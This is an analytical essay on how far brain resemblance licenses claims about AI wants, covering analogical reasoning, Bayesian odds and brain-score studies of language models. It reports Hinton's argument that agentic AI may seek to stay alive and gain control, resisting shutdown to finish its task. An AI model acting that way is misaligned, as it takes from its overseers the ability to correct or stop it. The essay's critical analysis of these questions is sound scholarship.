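# How far the brain analogy licenses conclusions about what AI systems want

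## The argument from brain resemblance and how to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The idea came from the study of nerve cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a neuron works as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and that a network of such neurons can do simple calculations. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio says they were in a sense describing "the very first artificial neural network". The large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents are also neural networks, and people often use what they know about brains to draw conclusions about what these systems want.

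People who compare AI systems to brains reach very different conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive" (Fortune, 2025). Agentic AI means systems that act over many steps to reach a goal. The following June, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he spoke of AI systems as "beings like us". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had argued the reverse in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), because AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Quintin Pope, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), draws on childhood instead of evolution. In a post featured on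 the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), he and Alex Turner argued that humans provide "an untapped wealth of evidence" about alignment, because people acquire their values by learning and AI systems may do so in a similar way.

A brain analogy is a claim that artificial neural networks resemble brains in some stated respect, used as a premise for a further conclusion. A premise licenses a conclusion if it makes the conclusion more probable, by an amount one can roughly state. A want is an internal state that steers a system's choices toward some outcome across varied situations, whether or not the system feels anything. For each of these statements, the question is how much, if at all, a resemblance to brains (or the lack of one) licenses a conclusion about wants.

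### Respects in which a network may resemble a brain

A network can resemble a brain in one respect and still differ greatly from it in others. The oldest resemblance, which few people dispute, is in the units and connections. Brains and artificial networks both store what they have learned in the strengths of connections, and AI took this principle from neuroscience, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

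The learning rule, which changes those strengths, is a looser match. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that neurons that are active together strengthen their links. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) includes the slogan version of his rule, "Neurons that fire together wire together". Language models learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that starts from the error at the network's output and works backward to compute how a small change in each connection's weight would change the error. Neuroscientists have found no circuit that does exactly this, although some think the brain approximates it.

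Two systems with different learning rules can arrive at similar representations. A representation is a pattern of activity in a network or brain that stands for some content, such as the meaning of a word. Researchers can measure whether the patterns match, and the internal activity of language models predicts some recorded brain activity.

Current models have moved away from the brain in their large-scale architecture. The design of convolutional networks, which process images, drew on the visual cortex. The transformer, which most language models have used since 2017, is based much less on the brain. The Transmitter's article points out that the transformer lacks the recurrent connections by which brain activity feeds back on itself, and that its "attention" mechanism multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to build out of neurons. A brain also has specialised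 parts, such as the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers, with no part designed to do the job of a hypothalamus.

The remaining two respects concern how the system came to be as it is. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a network to increase or reduce. Researchers can write down a language model's objective, but they still argue over whether a brain has a single one. The history of selection is the process that chose the design. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses how separate selection and learning are in most animals, since what a generation learns is lost when it dies and only changed genes carry information forward.

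### What people infer from the resemblance

The most modest inference from brain resemblance is about capability, or what a system is able to do. Brains are physical networks that recognise faces, so a physical network can recognise faces, and it is reasonable to expect that an artificial one could. This is a respectable argument about capability, but it supports no conclusion about motive. Wings explain lift in both aircraft and birds, but they don't give aircraft a bird's drive to migrate or build nests. Similarly, a chess network trained on reward for winning plays to win, but the same units and connections learn to lose if the sign of the reward is reversed. The brain analogy implies that some setting of the weights would produce a behaviour, but what a system wants depends on the setting that training reached.

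It is easy to slide from claims about what AI systems can do to claims about what they want. Hinton predicted at a 2026 conference that there isn't "anything about us that the AIs won't get in the end" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Recent progress supports this as a forecast about skills. But "anything about us" also includes hunger, jealousy and the fear of death, and progress in skills is no evidence that AI systems will get those. Ordinary language makes the two claims easier to confuse. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, collect everyday phrases such as a laptop that is "sleeping" and a camera that "sees", and argue that comparing computers to brains grants the computer more wisdom than it is due. They cite Earl MacCormac's 1984 warning that once people forget a metaphor is a metaphor, they assume that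 both sides possess an attribute in the same way.

Evidence for one kind of motive may be worthless for another. A drive is a want that evolution or a designer built in and that the system did not learn as a means to something else. Hunger is the standard example. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as a traveller looks for a petrol station without caring about petrol. Zador and LeCun deny that AI has a survival drive. Hinton's claim that AI will try to stay alive is about an instrumental goal. In the same speech, he called staying alive one of two "subgoals" that smart systems will develop, the other being to get more control. He repeated the point in September 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that an AI may act to ensure its own survival so that it can carry out its mission,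 and that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

So Hinton and his two opponents could all be right about survival, since a system without any survival instinct may still resist a shutdown that would interrupt its work. The subgoal argument hardly depends on resemblance to a brain. Its premises are that the system has a goal, can foresee that being switched off would defeat that goal, and can do something about it. Brain resemblance supports at most the premise about foresight, which is a capability. One can, at least in principle, tell a drive from an instrumental goal by removing the purpose the behaviour serves. A system with a survival drive will keep protecting itself after its task is finished, while one that protected itself only for the sake of the task will no longer have a reason to.

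Emotion is harder to define because the word usually includes feeling. In *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton set out to dispute the idea that AI systems cannot have emotions or genuine desires. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Hinton's talk of "beings" by saying that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" which they train to predict the language of actual beings. Much of this dispute is about consciousness, which the narrower notion of a functional emotion avoids. A functional emotion is a pattern of behaviour like that of a person in an emotion, produced by an internal representation of that emotion, with no claim that anything is felt. Resemblance in representations is directly relevant to functional emotions because a representation is part of the definition. It may be irrelevant to drives, since a novelist can represent hunger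 in detail without being hungry.

### When a shared feature supports a further one

Philosophers of science have long studied this kind of argument. In its simplest form, we know that system S resembles system T in some respects and that S has a further feature Q, and we conclude that T has Q or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses an example from Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants.

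The strength of an argument from analogy depends mostly on whether the resemblances are relevant to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and a later argument about Mars shows how much that qualification matters. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the analogy gives more support for life on ancient Mars, even though the resemblance is weaker.

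In 1966, Mary Hesse made relevance part of the structure of an argument from analogy. She arranged the analogy in two columns, one for each system. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the systems, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect features within one system, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. Hesse set three requirements for the argument. The similarities must include observable ones. The vertical relations in the known system must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new system. And the essential properties and causal relations of the known system must not be among the things the new system is known to lack.

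Hesse's causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, which points did attract. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points, only that they regularly went together. Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps Hesse's insight but loosens her requirement, replacing it with two conditions. Prior association requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the further one; the connection may be causal, statistical or, in mathematics, a proof. Potential for generalization requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would break it.

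The connection that matters for an animal's drive is causal, so Hesse's stricter version fits well enough. The argument that language models may come to hunger for something because they have weighted connections, as brains do, fails Bartha's first condition, so the second does not arise. Hunger in an animal does depend on neurons and their connections, but so does everything else the brain does, and most of that produces no hunger. Damage to a rat's lateral hypothalamus may stop it eating altogether, while damage to its visual cortex takes away its sight but not its appetite, although the visual cortex is just as full of modifiable connections. Hunger depends on a particular circuit that receives signals about the state of the body.

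### The same test in odds

Hesse and Bartha give a way to throw out bad analogies, but no way to say how much a good one is worth. For that one can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the system has the drive divided by the probability that it does not, before considering the resemblance. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the resemblance if the system has the drive, divided by the probability of finding it if the system lacks the drive.

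Imagine 100 delivery robots that run on neural networks. Ten have a drive to keep their batteries charged, and the other 90 charge only so that they can deliver parcels. For a robot picked at random, the prior odds that it has the drive are 1 to 9. Like a brain, the robot stores what it has learned in weighted connections. All 100 robots do this, so the probability of observing it is 1 whether or not a robot has the drive. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds are still 1 to 9, so this resemblance to a brain is not evidence that the robot has the drive.

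Suppose instead that the robot's training rewarded it for its own battery level, much as food rewards a hungry animal. Eight of the ten robots with the drive had such training, as did nine of the 90 without the drive. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, which is 8. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 8:9, and the probability that the robot has the drive rises from 10% to about 47%.

Pharmacology offers an example of an informative resemblance. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a synthetic compound, meperidine, and saw their tails curl into an S, which until then only morphine had caused. He conjectured that meperidine would share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests, eventually in humans, showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tail was informative because drugs unlike morphine rarely cause it, whereas many drugs change an animal's behaviour in some way.

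The rule also applies to differences between brains and AI systems, which people use to argue that AI *cannot* want things. Finding that a feature is absent lowers the odds of a drive if, and only if, finding it present would raise them. Learning that a robot's training never rewarded battery level, for example, lowers the odds from 1:9 to 2:81. But someone who grants that recurrent connections would not be evidence of a survival drive cannot treat their absence as evidence against one.

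Having units and connections does make a system more likely to want something than a stone, which has neither and wants nothing. But anyone who asks what a language model wants already knows that it is a neural network, so that fact is already in the prior, and citing it as new evidence counts it twice. People make a similar mistake when they treat every resemblance as separate evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the features are independent of each other, given the presence or absence of the drive. A model that writes like a person about fear, pain and death shows three resemblances, but they probably all come from the human text it learned from, so together they provide little more evidence than one would.

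Assessing an analogy still takes judgment. Bartha (2020) agrees with his critic John Norton that no universal formal scheme for analogical reasoning exists, and *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's own criteria rely on ambiguous terms such as "relevant" and "critical". The odds form improves on those terms by asking about frequencies instead, but nobody has counted the AI systems with and without drives, so the two probabilities have to come from knowledge of how drives arise. Often one can say only that a ratio is close to 1, or perhaps 2 or 3, or clearly large. An analogy with a ratio near 1 can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes support for a conclusion from a weaker kind of plausibility, which means only that an idea deserves investigation. The brain may be a good guide to what to look for inside a language model, whether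 or not one finds it.

### How a language model learns and how an animal learns

The argument depends on how wants arise, and therefore on how models learn. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 3 if it was 5%. Training aims to reduce the average penalty. Backpropagation shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Models aren't given a dictionary, but a book excerpt by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026) describes how they develop a system for representing what words mean merely by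 getting better at predicting the next word.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and set it tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. They use the scores for reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions followed by reward more likely. The reward is a number, and if an answer scores better than the model's usual attempts, training changes the weights to make similar answers more likely.

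An animal's genes build sensors for blood sugar, temperature and tissue damage, along with circuits that make some events rewarding and others painful. The animal then learns which sights, sounds and actions lead to those events. It also learns a good deal without reward. For example, rats that wander through a maze with no food in it still learn the layout. How rewarding an event is depends on the state of the body, so a rat that has eaten its fill will work much less for another food pellet.

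| | Language model | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Text, mostly by people; then examples, ratings and automatic checks that developers choose | The senses, and innate circuits that respond to food, pain, warmth and the like |
| What is rewarded | In pretraining nothing, there is only an error to reduce; in RL, answers and actions that score well | Largely what helped ancestors to survive and breed, such as food in hunger |
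| Body and bodily needs | No body to keep in balance; the operator supplies the power | A body that dies unless energy, water and temperature stay within limits |
| Persistence of internal state | Weights usually stay fixed in use; activity depends on the text in the current input | Brain activity, hormones and connection strengths carry over from moment to moment |
| Selection history | Developers keep some designs and versions and drop others | Natural selection over very many generations |

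These differences do not all count equally. The absence of bodily needs is a critical difference, in Bartha's sense, for any inference that AI systems have hunger or thirst, because those drives regulate bodily needs. It does not weaken an inference about instrumental goals.

An AI system may not need a persistent internal state to have wants. The Transmitter's article observes that a transformer carries no memory of its states from one time step to the next and works instead from an input that grows longer as it writes. (In practice the software stores intermediate results, but it could recompute them from the text.) ChatGPT, for example, cannot on its own wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada. The article uses this striking difference from a brain to cast doubt on machine consciousness. But a want only needs to steer choices across varied situations, and a disposition stored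 in fixed weights can do that every time the model runs.

The model's way of existing does make the meaning of "survival" unclear. Hinton has pointed out that many copies of one model can run on different hardware, and that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", as MIT Sloan quotes him. An animal has one body, and its learning dies with it. Saying that a model wants to survive as we do doesn't specify whether it might protect the running program, the file of weights, some future version of itself or just the completion of its task, and these can conflict.

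Training on human text gives a rival explanation for much lifelike behaviour. People often write about not wanting to die, and a model that learned to predict their sentences will produce similar ones whether or not any internal state steers it toward staying in operation. The sentences alone are therefore almost no evidence of such a state (their likelihood ratio is near 1). Marcus's remark about interactive fiction is right on this point, but that doesn't settle the matter in his favour, because a model could also learn from human text a state that steers its choices, and such a state would be a want wherever it came from.

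On selection, Hinton has argued that the history of AI is becoming more like our own. In the talk that Lichtenberg reports, he traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, and said that the race between companies will likewise lead to things that "aren't nice beings towards us". Both cases involve competition, but the conditions for success differ. Among chimps, on Hinton's account, competition produced nastiness because groups that were loyal within and fierce toward outsiders did better. An AI model has successors if customers pay for it and developers approve of it, which seems to favour pleasing people (a trait with its own dangers). Competition has not been shown to produce nastiness under these conditions. Hinton also worries that everybody is going for more intelligence and hardly anyone is working on making AI systems care about us. One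 can check this claim by looking at where companies put their effort, without relying on the comparison with chimps.

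## Language models that predict brain recordings

Researchers can measure the resemblance between a network and a brain most easily by comparing their representations. In 2021 one group reported that language models matched brain recordings about as well as the noise in the recordings allows. A reader who hears that a model matches the brain at "nearly 100%" may conclude that it shares more with us than a way of handling sentences, but whether that follows depends on what the scores measure.

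### How to compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) gave most weight to recordings called the Pereira dataset. In one experiment nine people read 384 sentences, and in another six people read 243. They read one sentence at a time during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The recordings form a table, Y, with a row for each sentence and a column for each voxel.

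The researchers then give the same sentences to the language model and note the activity of every unit in one of its layers. This produces a second table, X, with a row for each sentence and a column for each unit. Next, they look for weights that turn the model's activity into the brain's activity. Many studies do this by ridge regression, which has the formula

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y contain only the sentences used for fitting, usually 80% of the total, and I is the identity matrix. λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a regression with more units than sentences can fit the recordings perfectly, including their noise.

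For the same reason, the test uses only the sentences that the regression has not seen. The researchers multiply the model's activity for those sentences by W and correlate the result with the recordings:

r = corr(Y_test, X_test W)

They repeat this five times, holding out a different fifth of the sentences each time, and average the results over voxels and people. They do this for every layer of the model and usually report the result for the best layer.

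The last step allows for noise. A person's brain doesn't respond to the same sentence in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation, the noise ceiling, by predicting each person's recordings from those of the other people and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. For the Pereira dataset the ceiling was 0.32. The brain score is the model's correlation divided by this ceiling, so a correlation of 0.16 scores 50%.

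A score of 100% on this dataset therefore means a correlation of 0.32, so the predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. The rest is noise, or activity that differs between people. This ceiling is an estimate, and a model can exceed it.

### Comparing similarities instead of predicting activity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. It asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different. For each pair of stimuli i and j, one calculates how different the two patterns of activity are, for example as

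D(i, j) = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the pattern that stimulus i produces. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. One does this separately for the model and for the brain, and then correlates the two lists of differences, usually by rank:

RSA = rank corr(D_model, D_brain)

If "dog" and "wolf" produce similar patterns in both systems, and "dog" and "invoice" produce different patterns in both, the RSA score will be high. RSA works even though one system has thousands of units and the other has voxels, because it measures how patterns differ within each system and then compares those differences across systems.

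RSA also works with few stimuli. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used it because each participant saw only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit a regression. This study too divided the result by a noise ceiling. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a related measure, compares how two systems arrange the same stimuli and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical.

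### The results that made the case

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best overall was GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. It scored close to 100% on the Pereira dataset and on recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), but only 32% on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was unrelated to brain scores. The group took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

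It was harder to explain why an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still averaged about 51% across the three datasets. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself might be somewhat brain-like.

ECoG follows brain activity on a much finer timescale than fMRI, so it can show what happens before a person hears a word. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) played a 30-minute podcast to nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on their brains. The recordings contained information about an upcoming word as much as 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word fitted the wrong prediction, and activity afterwards fitted the word people heard. Fifty other people read the transcript and guessed every next word. They were right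 28% of the time, and the words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (r = 0.79).

Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether context helps predict brain activity. A static word embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so "shot" gets the same numbers in a sentence about a camera as in one about a bar. Static embeddings predicted activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, while GPT-2's representations, which change with the preceding words, predicted activity at 208.

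Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied a much larger group, 102 Dutch speakers who read isolated sentences. They trained 36 transformers from scratch on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saved each at about 100 stages to track how its match with the brain changed during training. Averaged over all voxels, a trained model's correlation with the fMRI recordings was 0.048, compared with 0.019 for untrained networks and a ceiling of 0.060. Correlations rose with accuracy at predicting words, but the most accurate models matched the brain slightly less well than some weaker ones. Caucheteux and King suggested that predicting words may not fully account for what the brain does with language.

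### Simpler explanations for a high score

A high score shows that something in the model's activity varies with something in the brain's, but what they share could be trivial. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets used in the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, and found a problem in how that study chose its test sentences. Idan Blank, a senior author on the 2024 paper, had also worked on the 2021 study.

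The fMRI signal changes slowly, so the response to one sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours in the same passage. Schrimpf and colleagues picked test sentences at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours among the sentences used for fitting. A regression could then do well just by identifying which passage a sentence came from. To show this, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no linguistic information, only numbers that were similar for sentences in the same passage and unrelated across passages. On the random splits, these features beat GPT2-XL and accounted for about 82% of what it explained in one Pereira experiment and 63% in the other.

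When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed. They also explained why untrained networks had done so well. They represented each sentence by adding up the model's activity over the sentence's words. In a random network, each word adds a small positive amount on average, so the total reflects the sentence's length. The network also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, so the total also reflects the sentence's place in the passage. Length and position together predicted the Pereira recordings better than the untrained network did, and adding the network's activity gave no improvement. For the trained model, length, position and static word embeddings explained most of the score, and word senses and sentence structure added a little.

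This removes most of the support for the claims that GPT2-XL explains nearly everything explainable in the Pereira recordings and that the transformer is brain-like before training. Caucheteux and King's early results are less affected, because they never split a group of five consecutive sentences between fitting and testing. The leak between neighbouring sentences therefore cannot explain why their trained networks did more than twice as well as the untrained ones.

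The role of context is also in doubt. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, largely in the same regions. But context-sensitive representations did not consistently predict brain activity better than static word embeddings, although they did predict some activity that static embeddings missed. Different layers of a model also predicted much the same regions. If models and brains processed language in matching stages, we would expect early layers to fit early stages of the brain's processing and later layers to fit later ones.

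*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sweeping negative result, but the result deserves less weight than readers might give it based on the numbers alone. The paper's procedure, L-PACT, requires a model to pass four tests. The model must predict recordings better than controls such as its own activity shifted in time, and it must reproduce the pattern of similarities that brains show with one another. Removing a particular language feature from the model must worsen its predictions for the matching brain signals, and the model's score must approach the level at which brain recordings predict one another. None of the 146 comparisons passed any of the four tests.

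In Jia's analysis, however, only 35 of 414 raw prediction scores were above zero. The models mostly failed to predict the recordings even before any strict control was applied, which is very different from what other groups have found. The failure may be due to these recordings and the way they were processed. Jia did confirm that the procedure could detect an artificial signal and that, in one dataset, one recording session from a human brain could stand in for another, but in a second dataset, one person's brain failed as a substitute for another's. The check with human brains covered only two of the four tests, similarity pattern and ceiling, so nobody knows whether a human brain would pass all four.

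Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested how much of a model's brain-similarity score remains without the correspondence between sentences and brain responses. Rahbar trained small Pythia language models with an added objective that pulled one layer's activity towards the fMRI responses to the 627 Pereira sentences. In the smallest model, similarity to the brain, measured by CKA, rose from about 0.10 to 0.34, against a ceiling of about 0.54. Rahbar then trained other copies using either brain responses paired with the wrong sentences or random numbers. These copies still reached 0.31 when compared with the real recordings.

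Across three model sizes, the broken targets recovered 83% to 92% of the score, partly because CKA is far from zero even for unrelated data of this kind. Rahbar had compressed the recordings to 128 dimensions, and a shuffled copy scored 0.204 (128/627) against the original. Anyone can calculate this baseline before training a model. The real recordings still gave a small but statistically reliable advantage of 0.03 to 0.07.

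Subtracting 83% to 92% from the earlier brain scores would be a mistake, because Rahbar trained the models towards the brain data and scored them on the same sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues used a regression and tested it on held-out sentences, where randomly re-paired brain responses would give a correlation near zero. Rahbar's method still applies to other studies, and researchers should recompute any score with the sentences and brain responses mismatched before interpreting it.

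### What survives

Some controls support the early results. Goldstein and colleagues swapped GPT-2's representations between different occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence got the representation from "monkey" in another. Their predictions became substantially worse. When they averaged the representations over all occurrences of each word, the advantage over static embeddings disappeared. These are good reasons to think that the match includes something about context, at least in ECoG recordings.

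There is also some evidence that language models and brains process language in corresponding stages. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that successive layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 correspond to successively later activity in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. Yang and colleagues found little sign of such an order, but they used fMRI, which takes an image only about every two seconds and could easily miss it.

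Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether any large trained transformer would match the brain. Three models with a similar architecture and training objective, but trained on proteins instead of text, did not. The match for language models survived when Parra reduced the recordings from about 200,000 dimensions to 50, so it was not a by-product of the high number of dimensions. These results answer the worry that the score is purely a statistical accident, but not Feghhi and colleagues' objection, because static word embeddings are also trained on human language.

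The evidence on both sides is less varied than the number of papers suggests. Schrimpf, Feghhi, Rahbar and Parra all used the Pereira recordings. Rahbar and Parra used no others, and Parra used data from only six people and 243 sentences. Yang and colleagues used only the *Little Prince* recordings. Jia, Rahbar and Parra each worked alone.

Language models trained on text represent words and sentences in a way that predicts some of the brain's response to them. This finding is secure and has held across several languages and recording methods. Much of the match comes from the meanings of individual words, and a smaller part from context. There is much weaker evidence that a model and the brain go through the same steps or learn by pursuing the same objective.

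### Why representations might match without shared motives

The obvious explanations for why language models can predict brain recordings do not involve motives. One is that the models learn from text written by people similar to those whose brains are recorded. People write "dog" near "bark" and "lead" because they associate these things, and a model that learns to predict their sentences picks up the associations. Its representations then resemble those of the people recorded.

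Language models may also predict brain recordings because models and brains both represent the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world that produced their data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Their main evidence was that better language models arranged concepts more like vision models did, although the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. The agreement was far from complete, reaching about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis is right, brains might converge on the same model too, because they also have to make sense of the world. For example, dogs are more like wolves than like chairs, and any system that learns enough about them will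 probably represent them that way.

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers an alternative account of why language models fit brain data: learning to predict words yields features that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may arrive at them by some other route. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, describes computational neuroscience work showing that people could learn from experience some language functions that researchers had thought innate. That would make a match between brains and models less surprising, since both would have learned from language. But this work is about what brains learn and doesn't address their innate drives.

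A language model may predict brain recordings because the model and the brain represent the same features of language. That similarity alone wouldn't show what the model wants, just as a smuggler and a coastguard could use identical charts of a coast while wanting different things.

### What a perfect score would show about wants

Suppose all the technical objections fail and some future model achieves a perfect score. To see what would follow, imagine two simple agents, A and B, each with two internal units. One unit tracks how many months the agent will keep running, and the other tracks how many of its tasks will get done. The units behave identically in both agents. Agent A rates an outcome by adding the two numbers, so its readout weights are (1, 1). Agent B adds them and reverses the sign, so its weights are (−1, −1).

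| Outcome | Activity of the two units in both agents | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off now, no tasks done | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off now, three tasks done | 0, 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Runs four months, no tasks done | 4, 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Runs four months, three tasks done | 4, 3 | 7 | −7 |

The four outcomes form six pairs. The straight-line distances between the patterns in each pair are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 3 in both agents, so RSA equals 1. A regression would also predict A's activity perfectly from B's. Yet the two agents have exactly opposite preferences. A's favourite outcome is to run for four months and finish its tasks, and B's is to be switched off at once with nothing done.

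Recording from the unit that computes the value would not help the researcher tell the agents apart. A's values of 0, 3, 4 and 7 are just as far apart as B's values of 0, −3, −4 and −7, so RSA on the value unit is also 1. A regression would predict A's value unit perfectly from B's by giving it a weight of −1. Neither method distinguishes liking from disliking. To distinguish the agents, the researcher has to observe what they choose or trace how the value affects their choices.

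The example is extreme, and in real networks representations and choices develop together. A system that never needs to distinguish two outcomes may not learn to represent them differently, and without different representations it cannot prefer one to the other. A model that represented being switched off and continuing to run in the same way could not want to avoid being switched off. A good match on some topic is therefore evidence that a model *could* have wants about it. It does not show that the model has them. A model may arrange emotion concepts much as people do, but that alone does not settle which of those emotions, if any, affect its behaviour.

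A high brain score would be evidence of a survival drive only if models with the drive got high scores more often than models without it, and there is no reason to expect that. Any model that has learned enough from human text scores fairly high on the usual tests, whatever else it has learned. On the tests of Schrimpf and colleagues, so did an untrained network with random weights, which had no drives. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so a high score barely changes the odds that a model has a survival drive.

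The location of the recordings further weakens the inference. Schrimpf and colleagues selected voxels and electrodes that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and Feghhi and colleagues focused on the same language network. An animal's drives do not come from this network. People who lose most of their language after a stroke still get hungry and pull their hands away from a flame. Even a perfect copy of the language network would therefore lack the link to drives that the analogy needs.

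The innate drives depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are central to AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI. Most brain-score studies leave these structures out. Yang and colleagues' models also predicted activity below the cortex, but the 16 subcortical regions in their atlas, such as the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, do not include the hypothalamus or brainstem. Even if a model predicted hypothalamic activity well during a story, that might show only that the hypothalamus responds to frightening passages and that the model represents which passages are frightening.

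### Whether changing a model's behaviour changes its score

If brain scores carried information about wants, we would expect them to change when post-training changes what a model is inclined to do. Several groups have compared models before and after post-training. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained to follow instructions with their original versions. The instruction-tuned versions were better at matching Chinese sentences with their English translations, and their activity correlated somewhat better with fMRI recordings. The introduction calls the gain in correlation significant, but the results section describes only "a trend toward significance".

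Other comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, cite one group that found a better match after instruction tuning and another that found no improvement. They also turned each of three language models into six "experts" on topics such as numbers, space and social life, by further training or by adding an instruction to the prompt. Each expert tended to predict activity best in the brain regions associated with its own topic. This held to some degree in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset and was statistically significant in 12, though the overall score hardly changed.

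What a model attends to can affect which parts of the brain it matches. The results with prompts are especially useful here because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A model that matches brain regions involved in thinking about other people after being prompted to focus on social matters has more social content in its current activity, but it has not necessarily come to care about other people.

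Ismayilzada and colleagues came closer to studying a difference in behaviour by comparing versions of the same Llama model with different post-training. They used fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking of creative uses for everyday objects. A version trained for creativity still matched the brain activity behind people's more creative answers but, unlike other versions, did not match the activity behind less creative ones. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning had a negative match with the activity behind creative answers. Post-training evidently changed how the models represented the task, but being creative when asked is a skill, and the experiment did not test whether either model preferred any outcome.

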